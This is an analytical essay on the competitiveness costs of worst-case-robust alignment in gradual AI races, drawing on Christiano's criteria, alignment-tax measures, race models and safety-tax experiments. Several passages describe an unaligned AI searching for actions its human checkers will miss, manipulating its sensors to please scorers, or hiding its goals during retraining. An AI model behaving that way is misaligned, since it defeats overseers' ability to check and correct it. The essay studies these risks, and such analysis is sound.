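# Competitiveness costs of worst-case-robust alignment methods in gradual AI races

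## The argument and its terms

AI alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers and users intend. Some alignment methods aim to keep a system safe even if it is smarter than the people who oversee it and works against them. Using these methods probably reduces performance or requires more money or time, so developers in close competition may choose not to use them. The methods would then protect nobody in worlds with such competition, however sound they are in theory.

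A gradual race is a period of years in which AI improves without a sudden jump and several developers stay close to the frontier. Many writers call this a slow, multipolar takeoff. In a fast takeoff, one system or laboratory quickly pulls away from all the others. A developer's lead is how long it would take the next developer to reach its current level, and current leads are short. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* cites figures from the research institute Epoch AI showing that the top place on its index of model capabilities has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, about four months behind the closed frontier. Both figures describe models that outsiders can test, and a laboratory may have a stronger one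 that it hasn't released.

An average-case method improves typical behaviour but gives no assurance about rare or deliberately chosen inputs. A worst-case-robust method must work on every input and against any capable adversary, including the AI system itself. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, base the choice between them on the stakes. Good average performance is a sensible aim unless a single action can be catastrophic, in which case the worst failure is what matters.

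Rare failures matter more when a capable adversary is looking for them. The essay *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* presents a hypothetical in which ten smart people check an unaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden traps. The AI is looking for an action that they will miss, and it will probably find one, even if such actions are a tiny fraction of all possible actions. The training algorithm, by contrast, does not look for dangerous models, so the risk from training depends on how common they are. Halving the share of dangerous models that training might produce is therefore real progress, while blocking half of the tricks open to a hostile model achieves very little. Human attackers, such as users who reword a forbidden request until the model complies, are adversaries too, but a defence against them may do nothing against a model with goals of its own.

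Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose essays of 2017 and 2018 supplied much of the vocabulary here, proposed a limited worst-case guarantee. No system performs well on every input, so he asked only that a system never respond to a bad input by competently pursuing an unintended goal. He called such failures malign, as distinct from benign failures, in which the system performs badly on something new. His guarantee may be much easier to achieve than good performance on every input, though he described his hope of drawing a sharp line between malign and benign failures as highly speculative.

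The alignment tax (many sources call it the safety tax) is the extra cost of an aligned AI system over the best unaligned alternative. The wiki entry *Alignment Tax* includes developer time, extra computation and lost performance as well as money. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. At the other extreme, avoiding an unsafe AI means giving up its capabilities, as in Christiano's joke that anyone can avoid building one by building a spreadsheet instead. The robustness tax is the part of the alignment tax that comes from making a system withstand adversarial inputs.

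The alignment tax is measured against what Christiano calls the unaligned benchmark, the most capable system that developers could build without regard to alignment. His 2018 example has three parts that train in parallel. A policy and a value function choose actions and improve through tree search, as in the game-playing system AlphaZero. A generative model predicts what the system will observe next, and a reward function learns from human scores which sequences of actions and observations people like. He thought that such a system, with very powerful networks, could plausibly outcompete humans but would be unsafe. It would search for whatever looks good to the scorers, for instance by controlling what reaches its sensors, and its networks might acquire goals that fit the training data but diverge from the intended goals elsewhere. The further an aligned system falls short of this benchmark,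 the more pressure everyone faces to give up on alignment and accept the risk.

### Christiano's three demands

In 2017 Christiano wrote that an alignment method should be secure, competitive and scalable. A secure method works even in the worst case, as if nature were an adversary, and its designers can argue for this without relying on test results alone. A competitive method produces an aligned system that is about as efficient and capable as the best AI anyone could build by any means, without needing much more data or computation or ruling out particular techniques. A scalable method works just as well when the underlying learning becomes much more powerful. A hand-written reward function probably isn't scalable, because a strong enough learner will exploit the gap between the function and what the engineers wanted.

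Scalability affects competitiveness because a method that breaks at each new level of capability needs new research each time, and a developer who waits for that research falls behind one who does not.

Christiano insisted on competitiveness because nobody can use an uncompetitive method unilaterally. If aligned systems are less efficient, then by default the most efficient systems will come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe. Regulation could prevent this within a country, with difficulty. It is harder between countries, since a less prudent country may overtake one that handicaps its own AI industry. Christiano expected society to be able and willing to accept some loss of efficiency for reliable alignment, but he argued that coordination gets harder as the loss grows. He also argued that researchers who settle for "slightly uncompetitive" are likely to fool themselves,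 because it is easy to see that a proposal is uncompetitive and very hard to say by how much.

Let R be the resources that go into an AI system and A(R) the part that goes to alignment research and running overhead. His more exact criterion for success is that A(R) grows more slowly than R, so that the fraction A(R)/R falls towards zero as systems grow stronger. If A(R) were the square root of R, for example, a system that takes 100 units would need 10 for alignment, or 10 percent, and one that takes 10,000 units would need 100, or 1 percent. A fixed overhead of 10 percent on every query fails the criterion at any scale, even if developers could easily accept it. A method that meets the criterion in the long run may still take too large a share of resources during the few years of the race.

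One commenter on the essay doubted that researchers would ever learn whether anyone can meet the demands. The commenter thought that years of work on robustness might produce neither a secure system nor a proof that none exists, while the systems in use might turn out robust enough never to fail catastrophically. Christiano replied that he saw no hard obstruction yet, and that clearly understanding one, if one exists, would itself help people prepare.

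### Kinds of competitiveness and kinds of tax

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, distinguishes three ways an AI system can be competitive. It is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it is as cheap to build and run, and date-competitive if it is ready as soon. Which kind matters most depends on the contest. In a long political struggle between factions, each side needs the most capable AI advisers it can get and cares little about their price, so performance matters most. In an economy that billions of AI agents gradually take over during several decades, cost matters alongside performance, and the date hardly matters. In a sudden takeoff, almost everything depends on the date, and a project whose system is twice as capable at half the price still loses if it is 100 days late. Kokotajlo offered these scenarios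 as illustrations, not forecasts.

Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written when he led the safety team at OpenAI, covers the same subject in terms of the burden on the developer.

- A performance tax is a loss of capability compared with the unaligned model. Leike converts it into computation: if the aligned model needs T percent more computation at run time to regain the lost performance, the tax is T percent. A model that always has to generate two answers and keep the better one carries a tax of 100 percent. (He prices four answers on a tenth of all tasks at 40 percent. By his own definition it is 30, because only three of the four runs are extra.)
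- A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, such as researchers' time and payment for human feedback. Leike guessed, roughly by his own account, that aligning InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned to follow instructions, cost 5 to 20 percent of what it cost to develop GPT-3, the model underneath.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between a finished pretrained model and a sufficiently aligned one. For GPT-3 the delay was about nine months; reusable code and data later brought it down to about three.

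The two lists partly overlap. If a developer uses extra computation to make up for lost performance, the performance tax becomes a running cost in Kokotajlo's sense. Leike's examples also give different results under Christiano's criterion. Most of InstructGPT's development cost did not depend on the size of the model, so if a system ten times as expensive needed the same effort, that effort would drop to between 0.5 and 2 percent of the system's cost. Generating every answer twice, by contrast, doubles the running cost at every scale.

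A three-month delay is longer than the seven weeks for which the median model led Epoch's index. But a developer falls behind only by the part of the delay that its rivals skip, and they run much the same alignment pipeline. Leike also warned that the saving may not last, because at some point the same techniques will no longer align more capable models.

### The argument in steps

With these terms, the case against relying on worst-case-robust methods in a gradual race is short.

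1. Making a system robust against an adversary more capable than people costs performance, money or time, compared with the unaligned benchmark.
2. In a gradual race competitors are so close together that a developer who bears this cost falls behind.
3. Without coordination, the frontier therefore belongs to developers who skip the method.
4. So the method does not protect the worlds in which a gradual race takes place.

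The argument requires the competitiveness cost of robustness to exceed what a developer in a close race can bear, a limit that race models try to calculate. Showing that robustness has some cost is not enough, since that is close to a truism. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, described two extremes on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021. If safety takes 1 percent more training time, perhaps every developer will agree to it, but the prospects are much worse if it takes a hundred times the computation and three more years of tests before deployment. Most real methods presumably fall somewhere between.

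The argument also assumes that the method only puts developers at a disadvantage. Byrnes pointed out that developers have selfish reasons to use it: they want their systems to stay under their control, they face legal and reputational risks, and they employ people who worry about their children. Other participants in the discussion disagreed about whether a slow takeoff would make developers more or less willing to accept the disadvantage. One expected that a few small laboratories could be persuaded to make a 10 percent sacrifice, but that a trillion-dollar company could not. Another replied that a slow takeoff leaves time for small and medium accidents, which frighten customers and regulators and so make safety profitable. Either effect could be stronger, and the argument holds only if the accidents influence developers less than the money at stake does.

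The clause "without coordination" is largely a cautious assumption. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* compares the demand for competitive methods with the cryptographer's assumption that an eavesdropper reads every message. Cryptographers do not believe this of most messages, but they assume it because a scheme that is secure under that assumption will also work in easier conditions. Likewise, much of the motivation for seeking competitive alignment methods is caution about coordination, and few of the researchers who seek them predict that there will be none. An uncompetitive method fails to meet this cautious standard, but developers might still use it in the actual world, where some coordination may exist. Calling such a method useless is a forecast about what developers will do, and it needs separate evidence.

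### The contrast with a fast takeoff

If the argument is specific to gradual races, a method with a high alignment tax ought to do better in a fast takeoff. Byrnes thought that a low tax matters in both cases, for different reasons. In a fast takeoff, some developers will accept the tax and others will not, and the outcome depends on one of those who accept it winning. In a gradual race, many developers have to agree to a sacrifice, and they are less likely to agree the larger it is.

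Byrnes then applied this reasoning to agent foundations, a theoretical branch of alignment research that the person asking the question expected to matter less in a slow takeoff. He judged that if successful research in this branch would yield only a high-tax method, that method would be almost certainly useless in a slow, multipolar takeoff and "probably useless" in a fast one, where there is at least a small chance that the careful developer is far enough ahead to use it and still win. He was not persuaded of this premise and doubted that researchers in the field would accept it.

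So the gap between the two cases is narrower than the argument suggests, and it depends on the kind of tax. Kokotajlo's example is iterated distillation and amplification, a scheme that trains AI systems to imitate humans and then scales them up. He rated it decent on date and weaker on cost and performance. Those weaknesses hardly matter in a sudden takeoff, provided that the system is good enough to start the takeoff and investors pay for it, but in a gradual economic contest they are a disadvantage for decades. The reverse is true of a method that is cheap to run but slow to get right. Since current leads last only weeks or months, delay is also a disadvantage in a gradual race like the present one, though not in Kokotajlo's drawn-out economic scenario.

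A slow takeoff leaves time to find methods that sacrifice less competitiveness, but Byrnes warned against counting on this. In his view, ten years might be enough if the solution were simple, required no sacrifices and was easy to explain, but getting every relevant developer to accept good practice could take years or decades after someone works it out.

### Which premises can be checked

Researchers can measure how much competitiveness each robust method sacrifices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that interpretability and verification tools, the family that offers the most rigorous assurances, are "rarely competitive performance-wise in practice". This supports the premise that robustness reduces competitiveness for current tools, but leaves the question open for future ones. *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* makes a more general argument. If a developer trains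 a system within a safe scheme from the start, it will be weaker than the cutting edge. If the developer instead trains a cutting-edge system and then retrains it for safety, the system may already have goals of its own and a reason to hide them. If both claims hold, retraining that keeps a system competitive cannot give a worst-case guarantee. However, the essay explicitly presents the first claim as a conjecture.

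Whether close competitors can absorb the cost can also be observed, but there is little evidence so far. Leike thought that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive where customers can switch easily. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less. He noted that the products also differed in other ways. The *International AI Safety Report* says only that firms that invest heavily in risk mitigation "may" face a competitive disadvantage. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) states that developers are more likely to adopt safety techniques with a low tax, and proposes one itself. That expectation is reasonable, but the paper does not measure adoption.

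The third premise concerns what developers do when a rival skips the safe option. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a version of it on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Pairs of participants chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward per round, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The data did not support either of the study's two preregistered predictions, that a higher maximum risk would make players more careful and that players' attitudes to risk would predict their choices.

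An exploratory analysis of 338 participants found that players chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so. The effect of position was less clear. Among pairs who had both just played Safe, the player further ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two full models (p = 0.048, against 0.113 in the other). The argument depends on how players respond to a rival's conduct, and that finding still needs a preregistered test. In one respect, the game also penalized recklessness more directly than the real situation would, because its setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas much of the harm from an unsafe AI system would fall on others.

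## How much cost a developer in a race can bear

The second premise of the argument is that a developer who accepts the cost of robustness in a close race falls behind. Whether that matters depends on the size of the cost, and race models can be used to calculate the largest cost a competitor would choose to bear. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a very simple model, which several later ones extend.

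### The basic model

There are n teams, each trying to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a random capability c, with all values between 0 and μ equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety), and its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins and builds its system, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

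A team's payoff is 1 if it wins with a safe system and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins with a safe system, the payoff is 1 − e, where e (enmity) is how much the team minds a rival's success. The team does not care who wins at e = 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster at e = 1.

Complete safety always reduces a team's capability by one unit, so the alignment tax for complete safety is 1/μ of the capability range. The larger μ is, the smaller that unit is relative to the differences in capability between teams. If μ is 10, two teams are typically several units apart, and one unit rarely changes who wins. If μ is 0.5, one unit is twice the whole capability range, and a team that skips safety can overtake everybody.

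Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, since organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be. All teams then face the same decision, and the solution is a safety level s that no team wants to abandon if the others keep to it (a symmetric Nash equilibrium). Each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n.

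- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the expected gain is εse/μ.
- In the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n, its system is now less safe by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(ne). If this value is more than 1, teams choose complete safety. The paper gives the same result, with a probability of disaster of 1 − s.

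With e = 1 and μ = 2, two teams choose full safety (s = 1), while four teams choose s = 0.5 and face a 50% chance of disaster. If safety requires half as much sacrifice of capability, so that μ = 4, the four teams also choose s = 1.

Dividing the formula by μ gives the largest share of the capability range that teams will give up for safety, 1/(ne). Teams that stop short of complete safety give up exactly this share, however much capability each unit of safety takes, so a method that takes less gives them more safety for the same sacrifice. They choose complete safety only if it takes no more than this share, which at e = 1 is half the range for two teams, a quarter for four and a tenth for ten. Enmity affects the limit as much as the number of teams does. At e = 0.1, four teams would give up as much as two and a half times the range, because they would much rather lose the race than risk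 a disaster.

### What a lead can pay for

If each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals', it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams take more risk, since they are unlikely to win otherwise. If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap Δ between the two best teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the second team, and losing is worth (1 − e)s. The two are equal at s = Δ/e, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it.

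Putting the earlier numbers into the paper's formulas gives these probabilities of disaster at e = 1:

| Teams and μ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 teams, μ = 2 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 4 teams, μ = 4 | 0% | 20% | 39% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own. Whether it is safer for them to know every team's capability or only their own depends on enmity and μ. If teams know only their own, the winner is reckless only when every team is weak, which becomes very unlikely as μ grows. If all capabilities are public, a close runner-up is enough to make the winner reckless.

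In a gradual race the runner-up is by definition close behind, so s = Δ/e is the most relevant result here. A leader can give up exactly its lead at e = 1, and twice its lead at e = 0.5 because the second team is less willing to gamble to overtake. If capability grows steadily, the lead can also be measured in time. Suppose that complete safety takes six months, that rivals skip it, and that the leader is seven weeks ahead, which is about how long the median model has stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index. At e = 1 the leader would choose a safety level of about 0.27, and it would choose complete safety only if the delay were seven weeks or less. At e = 0.5 it would accept a delay of up to fourteen weeks for complete safety. Time at the top of an index is only a rough proxy for a lead, so these figures indicate an order of magnitude at best.

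### When the cheap method is nearly safe

Teams in the basic model can choose any level of safety, and each added unit reduces their competitiveness by the same amount. Choosing between an average-case method and a worst-case-robust one is more like choosing between two fixed combinations of safety and competitiveness. The paper does not cover this case, but its assumptions are enough to work it out.

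Suppose that a basic method doesn't reduce a team's capability and is safe with probability q, while a robust method is completely safe but reduces capability by a share d of the capability range. Assume also that e = 1 and that no team knows its own capability or any other team's. If all n teams use the robust method, each has an expected payoff of 1/n. A team that switches to the basic method wins with probability d + (1 − dⁿ)/n, so its expected payoff is q times that probability.

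With four teams and a cheap method that is 50 percent safe, a team gains by switching to the cheap method once d exceeds about 25 percent. If the cheap method is 90 percent safe, that threshold falls to about 3 percent. The cost that a competitor will accept for a guarantee therefore depends heavily on how safe it believes the alternative is. Developers who think that average-case methods probably work will give up very little competitiveness for robustness, even though a 10 percent chance of disaster would be a very serious risk for everyone else.

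### Luck, and the developer who is behind

In the basic 2013 model the highest score always wins, so two teams that know they are equally capable choose no safety at all. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A state's chance of winning rises smoothly with its lead in score, at a rate that depends on a parameter m, called decisiveness. If m is very large, the result is the basic model. If m is close to zero, the race is almost a lottery and neither state gains from reducing safety.

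The formula for the chance of winning implies that two equally capable states that know they are equal choose a safety level of s = 2/(me), capped at 1. At e = 1, s is 0.2 for m = 10, 0.4 for m = 5 and 1 (complete safety) for m = 2. So even developers with no lead can maintain some safety if winning depends partly on luck.

A gradual race may not have a low m. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when researchers are still searching for an idea that works, and high when they are improving an existing technology. A series of models that each improve on the last with more computation looks more like the high case. Luck also changes the effect of information. Public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is very decisive (high m). In their main numerical example, the two are equally risky at about m = 6.

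In another version of the model, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Safety then falls, because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This version is closer to a gradual race, in which every developer releases systems, not only the leader.

Models differ on whether a developer that is well behind will cut corners, because it cannot win otherwise, or give up and have no reason to take risks. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), find that the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up, if rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise this work as showing that a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. A wide lead therefore doesn't guarantee a safe race, although it does let the leader give up more competitiveness for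 safety.

Beliefs about the gap can matter more than the gap itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of intercontinental missiles in the late 1950s. The Soviet leadership exaggerated its arsenal, apparently hoping the United States would give up the contest. Instead, the United States believed it was behind and built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4.

### The safety tax as a scaling exponent

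The models above use a fixed price of safety, but in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) the price changes with performance. Each developer buys computation and divides it between performance and safety. Performance is proportional to Xᵖ, the computation spent on performance, raised to the power β. Safety is measured as the odds of avoiding a disaster. It is proportional to Xˢ, the computation spent on safety, raised to the power α and then divided by performance raised to the power θ. The exponent θ is the paper's measure of the safety tax. If θ is 1 and performance doubles, the odds of a safe outcome halve unless the developer spends more on safety.

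If α = β = 0.5 and a developer doubles both kinds of spending, the odds of safety rise by 19 percent when θ = 0.5 and fall by 29 percent when θ = 2. The turning point is θ = α/β, which here is 1. Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, a higher price of computation makes the race safer only if θ is above this point. Their model is too complex to solve exactly, so they tested this and their other claims numerically at many parameter values but did not prove them.

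The same turning point, θ = α/β, determines whether a method meets Christiano's criterion that the share of resources for alignment should shrink as systems grow. To keep the odds of safety constant, spending on safety must grow in proportion to spending on performance raised to the power θβ/α. If θ is below α/β, the share spent on safety falls towards zero. With α = β and θ = 0.5, for example, safety spending needs to grow only with the square root of performance spending. If θ is above α/β, the share grows, and a tax that competitors can bear today may become too large within a few generations of models.

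Their results on subsidies also show how much a lead matters. If one developer gets cheap enough computation, its rivals effectively cannot compete, and it can spend enough on safety to make disaster arbitrarily unlikely. This holds only if the reward for winning is fixed, so that the favoured developer gains nothing from going further. Smaller subsidies can make the race more dangerous, even when they go to a somewhat more cautious developer, because its rival may cut safety to keep up.

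### Whether a worse disaster deters anyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In its model, two players each decide whether to deploy an AI system first. The system costs I to deploy, is worth V if it is safe, and is safe with probability q. If it is unsafe, both players suffer damage D. The second mover receives a share S of the value, which Tan assumes is close to zero.

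The leader's expected payoff is (1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I, and the follower's is SqV − (1 − q)D. The damage term is the same in both, so a player prefers to deploy first whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)q), however large D is. But the leader's expected payoff is positive only if V exceeds (I + (1 − q)D)/((1 − S)q). Tan calls the range of V between these two thresholds the suicide region, because players there deploy even though they expect a net loss.

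If I = 1, q = 0.8, S = 0 and D = 10, players deploy once V passes 1.25, although they expect a loss until V reaches 3.75. If D doubles to 20, they still deploy once V passes 1.25, but they expect a loss until V reaches 6.25. A greater danger therefore widens the range of V in which players deploy at an expected loss, without deterring any of them. Tan infers that a limited disaster would not slow the race unless it led to new rules that change the payoffs.

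The disaster term also cancels in the 2013 model, where the value of winning instead of losing is se. Teams in that model still limit how much safety they cut, because cutting it makes their own systems more dangerous in the cases where they would have won anyway. Tan's players don't have this reason for restraint. They choose only whether to go first, and if they hold back, the rival deploys an equally risky system. If the rival would instead deploy later, after more safety research, holding back would lower the risk and D would stay in the comparison.

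Tan's result depends on the assumption that the rival is about to deploy anyway. Tan acknowledges this and contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players can still choose whether to race. In their model, cooperation is stable if the loss from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan's bleak conclusion fits the last days of a race for a single decisive prize better than years of competition.

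Tan also suggests three changes that would help. If the second mover received a quarter of the value, the threshold for deploying first would double, and if it received half, the threshold would become infinite. A regulator could also require a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys without independent safety certification. Closing the region completely would require a deposit of 2D, which he concedes nobody could pay when D is the cost of a global catastrophe. Finally, if the leader had reliable proof that its rival could not deploy for a long time, it could put safety first, at least until the rival came close.

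### Repeated releases, customers and regulators

Most of these models have a single winner. In a gradual race, several developers sell products at once, and one that comes second this year still earns revenue and may lead next year. Because losing a round does less harm than losing the whole race, e is lower in the 2013 model and S is higher in Tan's. Both changes let developers bear a larger tax.

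But a small tax can also add up over repeated releases. Suppose two developers each need six months to produce a new model, and one spends another month on alignment before starting the next. After six releases, it is six months behind. If it can do the alignment work while the next model trains, it stays only one month behind. A developer that loses sales may also have less to spend on its next model. Jensen and colleagues leave decisions over several periods to future work, and none of the models discussed here shows how large these effects are.

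Teams in the 2013 model know exactly how much competitiveness they must give up for a given level of safety. Real developers have to guess, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee safety against a system more capable than people, however much they sacrifice. Wrong beliefs can make the race safer or more dangerous. A developer that underestimates how hard safety is will devote too little to it. In Tan's model, a developer that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has an additional reason to deploy first, and this reason becomes stronger as the possible disaster gets worse.

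These models also assume that harm is shared equally. In a gradual race, many failures would be smaller and mainly hurt the developer responsible, which strengthens the selfish reasons for safety that Byrnes listed and lowers the net tax. A developer has less selfish reason to prevent a catastrophe that harms everyone, which is the kind of failure that worst-case-robust methods are supposed to prevent.

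Customers can reduce the tax in a similar way. Jensen and colleagues note that θ may be low or even negative where the market rewards only safe products, giving self-driving cars as an example. A reader of the 2013 paper made a related point in a discussion collected under the LessWrong tag *ai arms race*, saying that developers need some kinds of safety for their systems to work in the real world at all. However, buyers can judge only the failures they see. They may pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes or resists human attackers, but they cannot distinguish a safe model from one that behaves well until it has a chance to act against its users. Market demand therefore supports average-case methods more than it supports guarantees against the AI system itself.

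Finally, the basic model has no regulator to impose the tax on every team, which would make it much easier to bear. If four teams with e = 1 and μ = 2 all move from s = 0.5 to s = 1, each still wins a quarter of the time, and its expected payoff doubles from 0.125 to 0.25. A rule requiring this would make all four better off, but without it each has a reason to lower s. The rule has to cover every serious competitor, which is difficult across borders, as Christiano also argued.

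Rivals might instead strike a deal. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models one in which the laggard agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. According to Jensen and colleagues, the leader has a reason to offer such a deal only if the two are not too close in capability. In a gradual race, rivals are usually too close for the leader to have that reason.

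## Preference training, a cheap method without worst-case guarantees

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an average-case method, is a useful comparison because developers adopted it without any rule requiring it. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes RLHF as a normal stage in making an assistant from a language model that only continues text.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used preference training to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

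1. Contractors write good answers to sample prompts, and the pretrained model learns to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to each prompt, and contractors rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these rankings.
3. The first model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model to raise its scores.

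About 40 contractors supplied the human data. The first step used about 13,000 prompts, the second used 33,000, and the third used 31,000 that needed no human labels. Modern systems often train on millions of examples, according to *From Tokens To Agents*, so this part of the cost has grown.

### What InstructGPT gained and lost

Contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Both models are long obsolete, but the result shows why developers wanted preference training, because the contractors thought it improved answers more than making the model over 100 times larger did.

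The reinforcement learning run for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, 1.6 percent of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. Leike guessed 5 to 20 percent for the total development cost, which also includes staff, contractors and code.

However, scores fell on the reading tests SQuAD and DROP, on HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text) and on French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax and warned that a technique with a high tax "might not see adoption". They reduced the losses by mixing more training on the original pretraining text into the third step. InstructGPT then scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still lower on the other three tests, and contractors liked its answers as much as before. The team also tried a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, but this lowered the reward and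 never fully restored the reading scores.

### What the usual measurement leaves out

Later studies mostly measure the tax in the same way. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same difference for reasoning tests but counts any improvement as zero, so its tax can never be negative.

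This definition is convenient because researchers can test both versions of the model. But it covers only the performance tax in Leike's list, so a nine-month delay or a large alignment team does not change the result.

The formula also compares a model with its own earlier version, whereas the unaligned benchmark is the best system that anyone could have built. If a method works only on models with a special structure, and those models are weaker than ordinary ones, the developer has lost performance before the first measurement, and the formula may still give a tax of zero. This unmeasured loss hardly matters for RLHF, which starts from whatever model pretraining produces, but it could be the largest part of the tax for methods that restrict how developers build a system.

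Ouyang and colleagues found that classification and question answering, which are common in standard benchmarks, made up only about 18 percent of what OpenAI's customers used the models for. A developer whose model scores lower on those benchmarks may therefore lose few customers.

### The safety tax in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when developers add safety training to such a model. They trained s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers. They used two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each question with a short fixed thought and an immediate refusal, while SafeChain includes long reasoning. The accuracy figures below are averages over two mathematics tests and one science test, and the last column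 gives the share of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

| Version of the model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With SafeChain added | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| With DirectRefusal added | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal eliminated nearly all harmful answers but lowered accuracy by more than reasoning training had raised it. Training on eight processors took only about 10 minutes for DirectRefusal and about 15 for SafeChain. A method can therefore have a very high performance tax even when its development tax is almost zero.

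The loss of accuracy also varied between models. On a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, SafeChain reduced accuracy on the science test by 1 point, and harmful answers fell from 51 to 42 percent. On a third model, LIMO32B, accuracy fell by 8 points and harmful answers rose slightly.

A careful developer would probably lose less than this. Huang and colleagues trained only on safety examples, whereas OpenAI had mixed in general material, and their models imitated fixed answers instead of learning from preferences. An earlier paper, SafeChain, had even found better reasoning on some tests.

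### Reducing the tax

Sun, Zhang and colleagues try to prevent the loss during training. At each step, safety training computes a gradient, the change to the model's parameters that would most quickly improve its results on the current data. Their method also computes gradients for small sets of general tasks, with 100 to 200 examples for each type of ability. It removes the part of the safety gradient that lies in the directions of these general gradients and updates the model with the remainder. For small steps, this leaves performance on the general tasks roughly unchanged.

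The experiments used two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, and 10,000 safety examples. The models were first trained to imitate good answers, then trained with direct preference optimization, a simpler method related to RLHF that learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a reward model. Higher scores are better on all three tests.

| Test | Model | Before | Standard training | With projection |
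|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Qwen | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Following instructions | Llama | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| General knowledge | Qwen | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |
| General knowledge | Llama | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |
| Refusing harmful requests | Qwen | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| Refusing harmful requests | Llama | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |

With projection, the loss in instruction-following almost disappears for Qwen, but about 10 of the original 24 points remain for Llama. Qwen's general knowledge falls slightly further with projection than without it. The paper's summary figure, an average gain of 43 percent for Qwen compared with 34 percent for standard training, combines safety and capability scores, so it can't show how much capability the model lost. In the simpler imitation-only setting, projection also lengthened training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes.

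*SAVeR²* applies a related projection only when the safety and reasoning gradients conflict. It claims to effectively eliminate the tax on models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters, although its mathematical argument also relies on small steps. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that a slight loss remained after earlier remedies.

*Alignment Pretraining* tests an intervention that comes before any of this training. It adds synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well to the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. These documents made up about 1 percent of the data. The models then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios. The share of misaligned choices fell from 45 to 9 percent, and from 40 to 6 percent on questions from sources that had no corresponding synthetic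 documents.

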